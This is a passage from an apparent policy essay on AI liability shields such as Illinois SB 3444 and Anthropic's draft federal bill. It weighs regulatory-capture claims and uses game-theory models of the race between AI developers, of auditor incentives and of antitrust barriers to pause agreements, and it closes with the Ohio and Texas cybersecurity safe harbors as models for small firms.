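| Illinois shield for catastrophes (SB 3444) | OpenAI | Most suits by victims of a catastrophe | Stalled in May 2026 |
| Federal antitrust waiver for safety talks | Anthropic | Claims that developers colluded | Administration officials attacked it |
| Federal override of some state AI safety laws | Anthropic, in its draft bill | State rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Anthropic is revising the wording |
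| Federal shield from injury claims | Nobody, in the statements that FedScoop and Teachout cite | Suits by victims | Bessent refused it |

Other officials did address the antitrust request. AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the administration called this "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. (Amodei had described the waiver he wanted as narrow, so either the private requests went further or the two sides disagree about what counts as broad.)

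Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson expressed similar suspicion on the day Bessent testified. He said he was giving a personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he objected to companies lobbying for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. In his view, they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge." Former commissioner Alvaro Bedoya accused the companies of seeking a cartel.

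Ferguson's theory is coherent. Regulations could keep newcomers out while an antitrust exemption let the established companies stop competing with one another, and the two together would be worse than either alone. But the theory doesn't involve a liability shield, so proof that the antitrust request was an attempt at capture would be little evidence of whether SB 3444 is one.

The developers also disagreed about antitrust. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed Amodei's plan, but Wright notes that the company's policy chief said it didn't currently think an antitrust waiver was necessary. Anthropic wanted the waiver but opposed the liability shield, which OpenAI supported. An antitrust exemption also had support in Congress before Amodei's essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow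 one in the annual defense bill. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether safety cooperation needs special protection at all.

### OpenAI's bill by Carpenter and Moss's standard

One reasonable test of whether SB 3444 serves the public interest is whether its shield would produce more safety than it removes. The bill does badly on that test because large developers would do almost nothing new in return. Two law professors made much the same criticism in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anat Lior of Drexel University objected that companies engaged in very dangerous activities are normally liable whatever their state of mind, whereas the bill would make victims prove intent or recklessness. Weil, who has worked with lawmakers on bills that would increase developers' liability, called the bill's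 approach "pretty indefensible."

OpenAI disputes this account of the public interest, saying the bill's approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. The point about access would be a good argument if fear of ruinous lawsuits were keeping useful models off the market, as it once kept suppliers from selling materials to implant makers. But OpenAI has kept releasing stronger models without a shield.

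Intent and action are easy to show. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes the bill as an OpenAI initiative, and the company publicly defended it. OpenAI told Munis that it hoped state laws would inform a national framework, so it may have seen Illinois as a model for Congress.

The accusation fails on the third requirement, because policy did not shift toward a shield. SB 3444 stalled, and the law that Illinois passed instead, with OpenAI's support, has no shield.

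At the federal level, policy has moved away from shields. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, although experts doubt that American law covers agents that go rogue. A bipartisan group of senators has pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. So SB 3444 was a failed attempt to get a favorable law. If another legislature passed a copy, the case for capture would be much stronger, because the evidence of OpenAI's intent already exists.

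### Anthropic's draft by the same standard

Anthropic opposed SB 3444, which its head of state and local government relations called a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." The company backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety plans and made them liable when a model seriously harmed a child.

Anthropic's opposition to a shield counts in its favor, but a company can oppose one for selfish reasons too. A developer that thinks its models are less likely than its competitors' to cause a disaster benefits when everyone stays liable, and Anthropic has built its reputation on safety.

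The federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 doesn't appear to shield developers from claims for damages, but it should still be judged by the same public-interest test, which compares the safety it adds with the checks it removes. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would add outside evaluators, who would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. In exchange, it would remove some existing checks. The department would need a court order to block a model, and could get one only if the risk was foreseeable, imminent and catastrophic. No other agency or official could suspend a model. States would lose their rules on disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but keep those on child safety and civil rights.

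California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 deal with those same subjects, and Anthropic supported both. Developers could pay the self-certified evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects the evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. Hashim says the draft would arguably make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today.

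Anthropic could reply that one federal rule is better than relying on a few states. That is a fair point in general, but a large developer releases the same model everywhere, so an Illinois audit already benefits people in Ohio. On the reported terms, the draft probably also fails the public-interest test.

The evidence on intent and action is that Anthropic wrote the draft and gave it to lawmakers. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that congressional offices wanted to see the company's published proposals in the form of a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this statement and replies that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. Carpenter and Moss's standard supports this reply, since it concerns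 what a company does to change policy.

Anthropic's public proposals have been stricter than its draft. In June 2026 it called for mandatory testing of advanced models (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November after the leak, outlines legislation based on five principles, which include embedded outside evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself, but not protection from lawsuits. Either the company thought Congress would pass only a weak bill, or it asks for less in private than in public. Its revised draft should help show which explanation is right.

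Anthropic's proposal is still a draft, so policy has not shifted, as with OpenAI. Both companies tried to replace a stronger check with a weaker one. OpenAI's bill would take claims away from people hurt in a disaster, and Anthropic's draft would take powers away from states and federal agencies. Both proposals fit corrosive capture better than the idea that large developers want rules to keep others out.

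### How well the theories fit

Under Stigler's theory, developers should have united behind a shield, but they did not. Anthropic opposed a bill that would have protected it as much as it protected OpenAI. In California, TechNet, a trade association whose members include some of the largest technology companies, opposed SB 813 even when the bill offered near-total immunity. If big developers had devised the shield to entrench themselves, their trade association should have been its main supporter.

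TechNet's opposition doesn't show that the shield was good for the public. At the Illinois hearing, its representative argued that differing state laws are hard for smaller companies to follow, and that companies might stop operating in a state that became an outlier. A trade association that would rather have no state rules could easily oppose a shield that comes with conditions.

Yandle's theory fits SB 813 better if the certifiers are the bootleggers. The bill would reward developers for buying certificates, so certifiers would profit whether or not it kept small developers out. The theory doesn't fit SB 3444 at all, because that bill would require no outside assessor and the safety advocates who commented on it publicly mostly opposed it.

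The size thresholds in recent state laws are good evidence against the theory of raising rivals' costs, because a company that wanted to burden small rivals would be unlikely to ask lawmakers to exempt them. Amodei answered the charge of capture in a post on X, saying that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that the federal testing Anthropic supports would be more rigorous for the most advanced models. He slightly overstated the exemption, since the $500 million threshold applies only to the law's heavier duties.

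However, this argument applies only to duties, because the same threshold in a shield would exclude small companies from a benefit. The competitors that worry the largest developers may not be small, either. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Anthropic wants restrictions on open-source models, and compares this to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could pass. A mandatory test that only a closed model could pass would raise an open-weight rival's costs, whatever the rival's revenue.

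Much of the other evidence for capture is about motive. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when it called for a slowdown. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as Semafor reported. These are reasons to read Anthropic's proposals closely. But nearly every company would gain from some of the laws it supports, so motive alone doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard.

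### Avoiding damages and excluding rivals

OpenAI's motive for wanting a shield could be simply to avoid paying damages, which has little to do with competitors. The two motives lead a company to ask for different terms:

| Term | To avoid damages | To exclude rivals | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety conditions | Cheap | Expensive, especially for small companies | Two documents, or a shortcut |
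| Participation | Optional | Compulsory, or demanded by customers | Optional |
| Eligibility | Unimportant, as long as the company qualifies | Only large companies | Only companies that have trained a frontier model |
| Harms covered | The ones that could cost it most | The ones its rivals' customers worry about | Catastrophes |
| Special treatment for incumbents | Unimportant | As much as possible | A waiver of the two documents for similar models |

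SB 3444 mostly matches the column for avoiding damages. The eligibility rule and the waiver fit the other motive, but both have innocent explanations. Only frontier models are likely to cause the disasters the bill covers, and the waiver makes some sense because it avoids evaluating nearly the same model twice. A company too small to qualify could not pay the damages from a catastrophe anyway.

The earlier figures also suggest that an optional shield is a poor way to hurt a competitor. Suppose the incumbent could choose between conditions that cost $0.4 million a year and conditions that cost $4 million. The entrant would gain $0.1 million a year under the cheaper conditions and would stay out of the scheme under the expensive ones. By choosing the expensive conditions, the incumbent would spend an extra $3.6 million a year to deprive its rival of $0.1 million.

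The choice makes more sense if customers insist on certified suppliers. The entrant would then give up at most about $23 million in sales before buying the certificate. If the incumbent won all of those sales at 15 cents of profit per dollar, it would gain $3.5 million, still slightly less than it spent. The strategy would be profitable only if several small rivals lost sales this way, and the other large developers would share the gain without having lobbied.

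A company that wants to exclude rivals should therefore prefer a mandate to a shield, and the mandates that OpenAI and Anthropic have supported in Illinois and California put their heaviest duties on companies like themselves. Someone at OpenAI may still have thought about competitors when the company proposed SB 3444. Even a company that wants a shield to avoid damages could end up keeping rivals out if customers start to demand certificates. Legislators should judge that effect separately from the motive.

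The danger of capture could grow after a shield becomes law. Today hundreds of judges and juries and 50 state attorneys general can decide whether a developer was careless, and no company can influence them all. Teachout argues that companies can control new regulatory regimes far more easily than old laws, and that spreading enforcement widely protects the public if one enforcer is captured. Ball's plan would move the decision about carelessness to a few private certifiers that depend on the largest developers for business and staff. Small changes to the standards over several years could then add up to the repeated pattern that Carpenter and Moss describe, without anyone proposing a new bill. SB 3444 has no certifier to capture, partly because it demands so little. Stronger conditions would probably do more for safety, but they would also give the largest developers more to gain from influencing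 whoever enforces them.

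## How a shield changes the race between AI developers

How much care a developer takes depends partly on its rivals. If it spends three extra months testing a model, a competitor may win its customers in the meantime. A liability shield could change how many companies are racing, or how much each gains by hurrying. In most models, the race is safer with fewer companies, so entrenchment might make it safer. But a shield is unlikely to have this benefit, because it would rarely push out a company that is actually racing. Its effect on the reward for hurrying matters more, and that effect depends on whether anyone verifies that developers are taking care.

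### Whether fewer developers make a safer race

The best-known model of the race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

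Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own, and that all n teams choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of a disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

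**s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)**

With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, teams in a two-team race take full precautions, but teams in a five-team race choose s = 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. Each team is less likely to win when there are five, so it has less to lose by being careless.

The risk also depends on what the teams know about each other and on how much skill counts. At μ = 1, dropping every precaution makes up for the largest possible gap in capability, while at μ = 6 it makes up for only a sixth of it. With e = 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

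| Each team knows | Skill counts little (μ = 1), 2 teams | Skill counts little, 5 teams | Skill counts a lot (μ = 6), 2 teams | Skill counts a lot, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

More teams usually mean more risk. The exception is a race in which capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In such a race, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

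In Armstrong's model, when everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, so it cuts corners if the runner-up is close. This gives some reason to worry about shields that require developers to publish what their models can do, but Armstrong's teams choose once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Pausing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that secretly keeps racing can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

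AI companies release new models every few months and can respond to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's result probably fits them better. If so, disclosure helps most when it covers models a company has not yet released. The transparency report in Illinois SB 3444 is published when the model is released, which is too late to give rivals advance notice of it.

A crowded race is also more dangerous in newer models. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, less of it goes to safety and more to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. UChicago Harris (2026) explains in a summary of the paper that a catastrophe would hurt firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

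Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers, not forecasts, to show how the chance of catastrophe changes with the number of competing labs. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Three labs put half their computing into making models more capable, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. With two labs, the share of computing falls to 11 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 53 percent. With four, they rise to 95 percent and 81 percent. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three labs would race at the assumed speed.

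In these models, a shield that reduced three frontier developers to two would make AI much safer. But a demanding shield might cost $4 million a year, which is a tiny part of a frontier developer's budget, so it seems unlikely to make any of the three leave. The companies it might push out adapt other developers' models for hospitals or law firms, and they aren't in this race. Losing them would reduce competition for customers without slowing frontier development.

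### A race between two developers

A small game shows how a shield changes the reward for hurrying. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, which could stand for $100 billion. Each chooses to be careful or fast. A fast developer beats a careful one 70 percent of the time, and two of the same kind have equal chances. A fast winner causes an accident 10 percent of the time and a careful winner 2 percent of the time. The winner pays damages of L after an accident. Each developer's expected payoff is then:

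| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Be careful** | 50 − 0.01L | 30 − 0.006L |
| **Be fast** | 70 − 0.07L | 50 − 0.05L |

For example, a fast developer facing a careful one has a 0.7 probability of winning 100 and a 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 probability of paying L.

Against a careful rival, a developer does better by being careful if 50 − 0.01L is more than 70 − 0.07L, which means L must exceed about 333. Against a fast rival, being careful is better only if L exceeds about 455. Below 333, both developers race, and the chance of an accident is 10 percent. Above 455, both are careful, and the chance is 2 percent. In between, each developer prefers to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

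If a shield protects a developer only when it was verifiably careful, a careful winner pays nothing and a fast winner still pays L. Being careful is then the better choice against a careful rival if L exceeds about 286, and against a fast rival if L exceeds 400. At L = 300, a race that was certain without the shield becomes avoidable. At L = 430, a race that was possible but avoidable without the shield can no longer happen. If L is 200, both developers race with or without the shield. If L is 600, both are careful either way, and the shield only takes compensation away from victims.

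The shield moves the thresholds so little because a careful developer seldom has an accident. At L = 333, it saves a careful developer facing a careful rival about 3.3, while going fast would add 20 to its expected winnings. Nearly all of the incentive to be careful comes from the damages that a fast developer still has to pay.

A shield that requires only published documents removes those damages. Against a careful rival, a developer then expects 70 if it goes fast and 50 if it is careful. Against a fast rival, it expects 50 if it goes fast and 30 if it is careful. Both developers therefore go fast, however large the harm, and neither gains from it, because each expects 50 whether both are fast or both are careful. SB 3444 comes close to this kind of shield, since developers set their own risk thresholds, although a reckless developer would still be liable.

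### What happens when verification is lax or slow

Between a shield for verified care and one for paperwork lies a shield whose auditors make mistakes. Suppose an auditor wrongly certifies some share of fast developers. Once that share passes about one in seven, care against a careful rival needs higher damages than it did with no shield at all. Against a fast rival, one in eight is enough. In Gujarat, before the experiment described earlier, 29 percent of all pollution audits falsely reported compliance. (The share among factories that broke the limit must have been higher still.)

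Verification also takes time. If it slows a careful developer enough to cut its chance of beating a fast one from 30 to 25 percent, the benefit of the shield disappears:

| Rule | Care pays against a careful rival if L exceeds | Care pays against a fast rival if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability, no shield | 333 | 455 |
| Shield for verified care | 286 | 400 |
| Same, but verification costs a careful developer 5 points of its chance against a fast one | 333 | 500 |
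| Same, but auditors certify 29% of fast developers | 402 | 563 |
| Shield for paperwork | Never | Never |

How auditors are paid affects how hard they look for problems. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators and governments reward the regulators. It compares a "bounty" for each unsafe company a regulator catches with a "vigilant" payment that every regulator gets unless the government finds it missed something it should have caught. In the model, the bounty undermines itself because companies can see how hard a regulator works and behave safely when it works hard. The regulator then catches nobody, earns no bounty and stops investing in good tests.

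Suppose good tests cost a regulator an extra $1 million per company. Under a bounty, the regulator loses that $1 million whenever the tests deter the company. Under a vigilant payment of $1.5 million, it keeps $500,000. A regulator that skips these tests keeps all $1.5 million if nobody notices the unsafe company it missed, so the payment encourages good testing only if the government discovers more than two-thirds of such misses. Waiting for accidents won't uncover that many, which is another reason to use surprise checks.

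A certifier that developers pay, and that loses its license if the government catches it being lax, has something like the "vigilant incentive" in the model by Bova and colleagues. But in that model every company must have a regulator and cannot choose a lenient one. With an optional shield, a fast developer can look for a lenient certifier or go without one. In the model, strict private regulators also slow companies down for little benefit when the risk of disaster is low and speed is valuable.

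### When the winner cannot pay

A court cannot collect more than the winner owns, which limits L, as with any judgment-proof company. Suppose an accident does 1,000 of harm. What happens depends on the wealth of the developers, including the prize:

| What the winner owns | Full liability | Shield for verified care |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Both careful | Both careful |
| 430 | Both careful or both fast | Both careful |
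| 300 | Both fast | Both careful or both fast |
| 150 | Both fast | Both fast |

The threat of damages makes a company careful only if its assets are worth at least about three times the prize for winning the race. A company whose main asset is its prospect of winning owns little more than the prize itself, so damages can't make it careful, with or without a shield. A company like Google, with large businesses outside AI, could be rich enough.

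The developers may also differ in wealth. If one owns 150, it races whatever the other does. The richer one is then certain to face a fast rival, so it is careful only if L exceeds 455, or 400 with the shield. Even when it is careful, the chance of an accident is 7.6 percent, and the poorer developer accounts for 7 percentage points of that.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the fear of a catastrophe won't restrain developers that courts can't restrain if the catastrophe would hurt everyone equally. Let π be the chance that a powerful AI is safe, V the value of being first, I the cost of deploying it and D each player's loss in a catastrophe. The developer that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I. Its rival, which gets no share of the prize, expects −(1 − π)D. The expected loss (1 − π)D is in both expressions, so it cancels, and deploying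 first is better whenever πV exceeds I.

Liability affects when developers deploy if only the first to deploy has to pay it. With π = 0.9, I = 10 and D = 100, developers deploy once V reaches 11, though together they would be better off waiting until it reaches 33. Private liability of 100 raises their threshold to 22, and liability of 200, or 2D, raises it to 33. A shield that removes private liability moves the threshold back to 11. Tan would require developers to post the money before deploying and forfeit it if they deploy without independent certification, but no company could post twice the cost of a global disaster.

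The cancellation is complete only because Tan assumes that the rival's system would be just as dangerous. In the two-developer game, care lowers the chance of an accident from 7.6 to 2 percent if the rival is careful and from 10 to 7.6 percent if the rival is fast. So a loss that both developers share would restrain them somewhat, but far less once one is already racing. Tan also finds that a developer that believes its model is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, and that this reason grows stronger with the size of the possible catastrophe.

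People may also respond less to penalties than these calculations assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players chose unsafe development about equally often whether the maximum was 60 or 90 percent. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so and after falling behind.

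The planned test compared 60 with 90 percent, and the patterns about opponents and position came from later exploration. The effect of being ahead was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The players were also not company boards advised by lawyers. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that raising L from 300 to 350 would make a real developer switch from fast to careful.

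### Rivals outside the shield

A foreign developer may have few assets that an American court can reach. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download is hard to sue because victims often can't tell which model a criminal used. Both therefore behave like the poorer developer in the game. They can race whether or not the United States adopts a shield, and they have little reason to seek one that requires verified care.

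The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by months rather than years, so shield conditions that take three months to meet could use up much of a leader's margin. In Gan's model, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize by about 1.08. A lab six months ahead of a single rival would win 61 percent of the time, and one three months ahead 56 percent. This modest loss suggests that a leader could spend a few months on testing if the tests were useful. But in the public-information version of Armstrong's race, the lead also gives a lab time for safety work, so tests that find nothing leave less time for tests that would find problems.

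The case for including open-weight developers in a shield is stronger than their legal position suggests. In Gan's model, if every lab published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. Real releases fall well short of that because they come with a delay and companies keep some research private. Foreign rivals also read the published findings, and Gan's model leaves them out, so it can't show whether their access outweighs the slowing effect of publication.

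### Who does the safety work

The game also leaves out the companies that build on the winner's model. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a creator who builds a general model and a specialist who adapts it for a particular use, such as in a hospital. Revenue grows with the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds. In their simplest example, if the two split the revenue evenly, each raises safety by 0.25, for a total of 0.50, and earns a profit of about 0.19.

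If a regulator requires the specialist to bring safety to at least 0.49, slightly below the product's previous level, the creator stops working on safety because the specialist has to make up the difference. The product ends up at 0.49, the creator's profit rises to about 0.25, and the specialist's falls almost to zero. Setting minimums for both companies instead, at 0.5 for the creator and 1 for the finished product, doubles safety and raises both profits to 0.25. Each company would have liked to promise the extra work without regulation, but neither could trust the other to do its part.

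A shield for the creator that leaves the specialist liable could have the same effect as the one-sided rule, because the creator knows that the specialist still has to worry about accidents. This is an analogy, since Laufer and colleagues model safety rules rather than lawsuits. The analogy is weaker for SB 3444, which covers only catastrophes, than for a shield that covered ordinary injuries to a hospital's patients.

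The effect may be smaller if a model's provider and its customers can bargain over the risk. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a case in which the provider passes the whole cost of its liability on to customers through higher fees, and nobody's investment in safety changes. If the same held in reverse, a shield would lower the fees and leave safety investment unchanged. But the paper also finds cases in which the provider's liability raises or lowers safety investment, depending on the kind of cost involved.

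### Agreements to slow down

Developers could escape the race by agreeing to be careful. With no shield and L = 300, each developer expects 35 if both race and 47 if both are careful, so both would gain from an agreement. But each could raise its payoff from 47 to 49 by breaking it. A shield for verified care raises the payoff for keeping the agreement to 50, which removes the financial incentive to break it. With a shield for paperwork, each developer expects 50 whether both race or both are careful, so neither has a financial reason to agree, and breaking an agreement would raise its payoff to 70.

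The newer models differ on whether one developer can start the slowdown alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think that if one firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond only weakly. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the pace that would be best for all of them together, its rivals reduce the share of their computing spent on research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Applying the same limit to every lab would cut that chance to 6 percent and lengthen the 18 months to 69. A shield that only one large developer joined would run into the same weak response from rivals, even if its conditions were strict.

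Audits do not limit how fast developers move either. In September 2026 Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed a White House accord on safety. The voluntary accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight at each company, but it does not limit speed. Gan estimates the effect of extra safety work by raising every lab's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 percent, but the labs also race harder, raising their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. Shield conditions that consist of audits would probably have a similar useful but limited effect. They would also change less at the six companies that signed the accord, which have already promised to hire outside auditors.

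Antitrust law is an obstacle to an agreement between developers to slow down, and Anthropic wanted a waiver from it. A shield against injury claims would not remove that obstacle. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts condemn some agreements to limit output without hearing any justification, and that the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense when engineers tried to ban competitive bidding. The features that make a pause credible, such as notice to rivals, verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

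The antitrust risk depends on how the pause is designed. A lab that pauses on its own breaks no law, while a formal pact between labs carries the most risk. Felstead thinks it would be easier to defend an arrangement in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, although one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products. A shield with private certifiers could work much like this if certifiers required a developer to hold back any model that failed a test. If only the developer that failed had to stop, the antitrust risk would be lower, but its rivals could use the time to overtake it.

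If Congress required every developer to stop at set danger levels, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an antitrust exemption for safety cooperation, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. Guidance might be enough for the milder cooperation described in Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), such as sharing test methods and reports of near misses. Labs could also pool computing power for safety tests, which would help smaller labs meet a shield's conditions.

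## How to design a shield small developers can use, and how to judge a real bill

Ohio and Texas have liability shields that small companies can qualify for, though they cover data breaches rather than AI. Each law protects a business from some claims after hackers steal personal data, if the business had a proper security program at the time. Small companies need this protection more than they used to. Workplace Privacy Report's *Texas Enacts Liability Shield from Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses* (2025) notes that plaintiffs' lawyers now sue small and midsize businesses over breaches that affected few people, as well as pursuing breaches that expose millions of records.

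### What Ohio and Texas tried

Ohio's 2018 shield, the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, gives any business or university an affirmative defense to tort claims that poor security caused a data breach. To qualify, the organization needs a written program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The right scale for the program depends on the organization's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools, so a dental practice can qualify with a much simpler program than a bank.

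Under the flexible test, nobody approves a small company's program in advance, so the company learns whether it was adequate only at the end of a lawsuit. According to Cooley's *Ohio Enacts Liability Safe Harbor for Entities That Maintain Specified Cybersecurity Programs*, a law firm's note, victims can be expected to bring their own expert, and even a company that did everything right may struggle to persuade a jury. The defense, which Mondaq's *Ohio Law Offers Safe Harbor to Companies Meeting Cyber Standards* compares to "a really small umbrella in a downpour," also leaves out contract and consumer-protection claims, which are common after a breach.

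The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) grades the conditions by number of employees instead:

| Employees | What the business must have |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | Simplified measures, including password policies and staff training |
| 20 to 99 | Moderate measures, including a basic set of controls from the Center for Internet Security |
| 100 to 249 | A full recognized framework, such as NIST's |
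| 250 or more | Not eligible |

This is much easier to follow, but a company loses the shield when it hires its 250th employee. The drafting could also undo the grading, because one clause requires every program to conform to a full framework while another lets the smallest businesses follow simplified measures. A court that applied both would hold a ten-person business to the full framework. An AI bill with graded conditions should state that the lighter ones replace the full ones.

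Texas also gives less protection than Ohio. It blocks only exemplary damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, so victims can still collect full compensation. *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches*, a note from another law firm, Shook, Hardy & Bacon, argues that a law this narrow and ambiguous does little to change a company's risks.

Nobody seems to know how many companies rely on either shield. Neither statute requires companies to register, so a company's use of the shield becomes visible only if somebody sues. Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis (2023) wrote in *Defining “Reasonable” Cybersecurity* that scholars had paid too little attention to state laws of this kind, and their own survey covered organizations in Indiana, not Ohio. Legislators like the idea. Risk & Insurance's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws Expand Across Six States, Offering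 Legal Protection* (2025) lists laws in Connecticut, Iowa, Ohio, Oregon, Tennessee and Utah. In Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick*, Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security calls it a promising model, but his organization publishes one of the frameworks that Ohio and Texas accept. These sources don't show whether small companies improved their security to get the shield.

### Who can join and what they must do

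A minimum size for eligibility, like the one in Illinois SB 3444, keeps the number of eligible developers small enough to check properly. It suits a shield against catastrophes, which only the most capable models are likely to cause. It makes little sense for everyday injuries, because a small company has as much reason as a large one to want protection from a $5 million claim.

Limiting the shield to companies below a maximum size, as Texas does, helps newcomers and takes little from victims, who could not have collected much from a small company. But it doesn't prompt any safety work from the developers whose models matter most, and it weakens the threat of lawsuits against companies that already have little to lose. Opening the shield to everyone and setting its conditions in tiers is better than a size limit, though it requires checking many more companies.

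The main objection to grading requirements by company size is that a small company can release a dangerous model. Twenty people can download a strong open-weight model, remove its safeguards and publish the result. Headcount is a tolerable guide to risk in cybersecurity, where a small business usually holds fewer records for hackers to steal, but it is almost useless for judging what an AI model can do.

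The conditions can depend on what a model can do rather than on company size. A company that adapts a tested model to summarize patient notes doesn't need to hire specialists in biological weapons, but it should check that its own training hasn't weakened the original safeguards. With one specialist instead of five, a $100,000 outside check and half the paperwork, the earlier estimate of $3.6 million a year falls to about $0.8 million. A company of the same size whose model could help design a pathogen would have to run the full set of tests. Company size could still determine how long the documents must be and how much time is allowed to write them.

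Someone has to measure capability before the rule can be based on it. Legislators often use computing power as a substitute, but Ball estimates that a given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, a newcomer could match this year's $100 million model for $10 million next year, and a $100 million threshold would not cover the new model. He also notes that many thresholds failed to capture reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from training after the main run.

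A better design would screen every applicant's model with the same automated tests, which cost thousands of dollars rather than millions, and require the expensive tests only for models that score above a set threshold. An outsider should run the screening, since a developer could otherwise tune a model to score just below the threshold.

This doesn't help a small company whose model is dangerous, because the company must still pay the full $3.6 million. A legislature that wants such companies in the market should help pay for their tests instead of waiving them.

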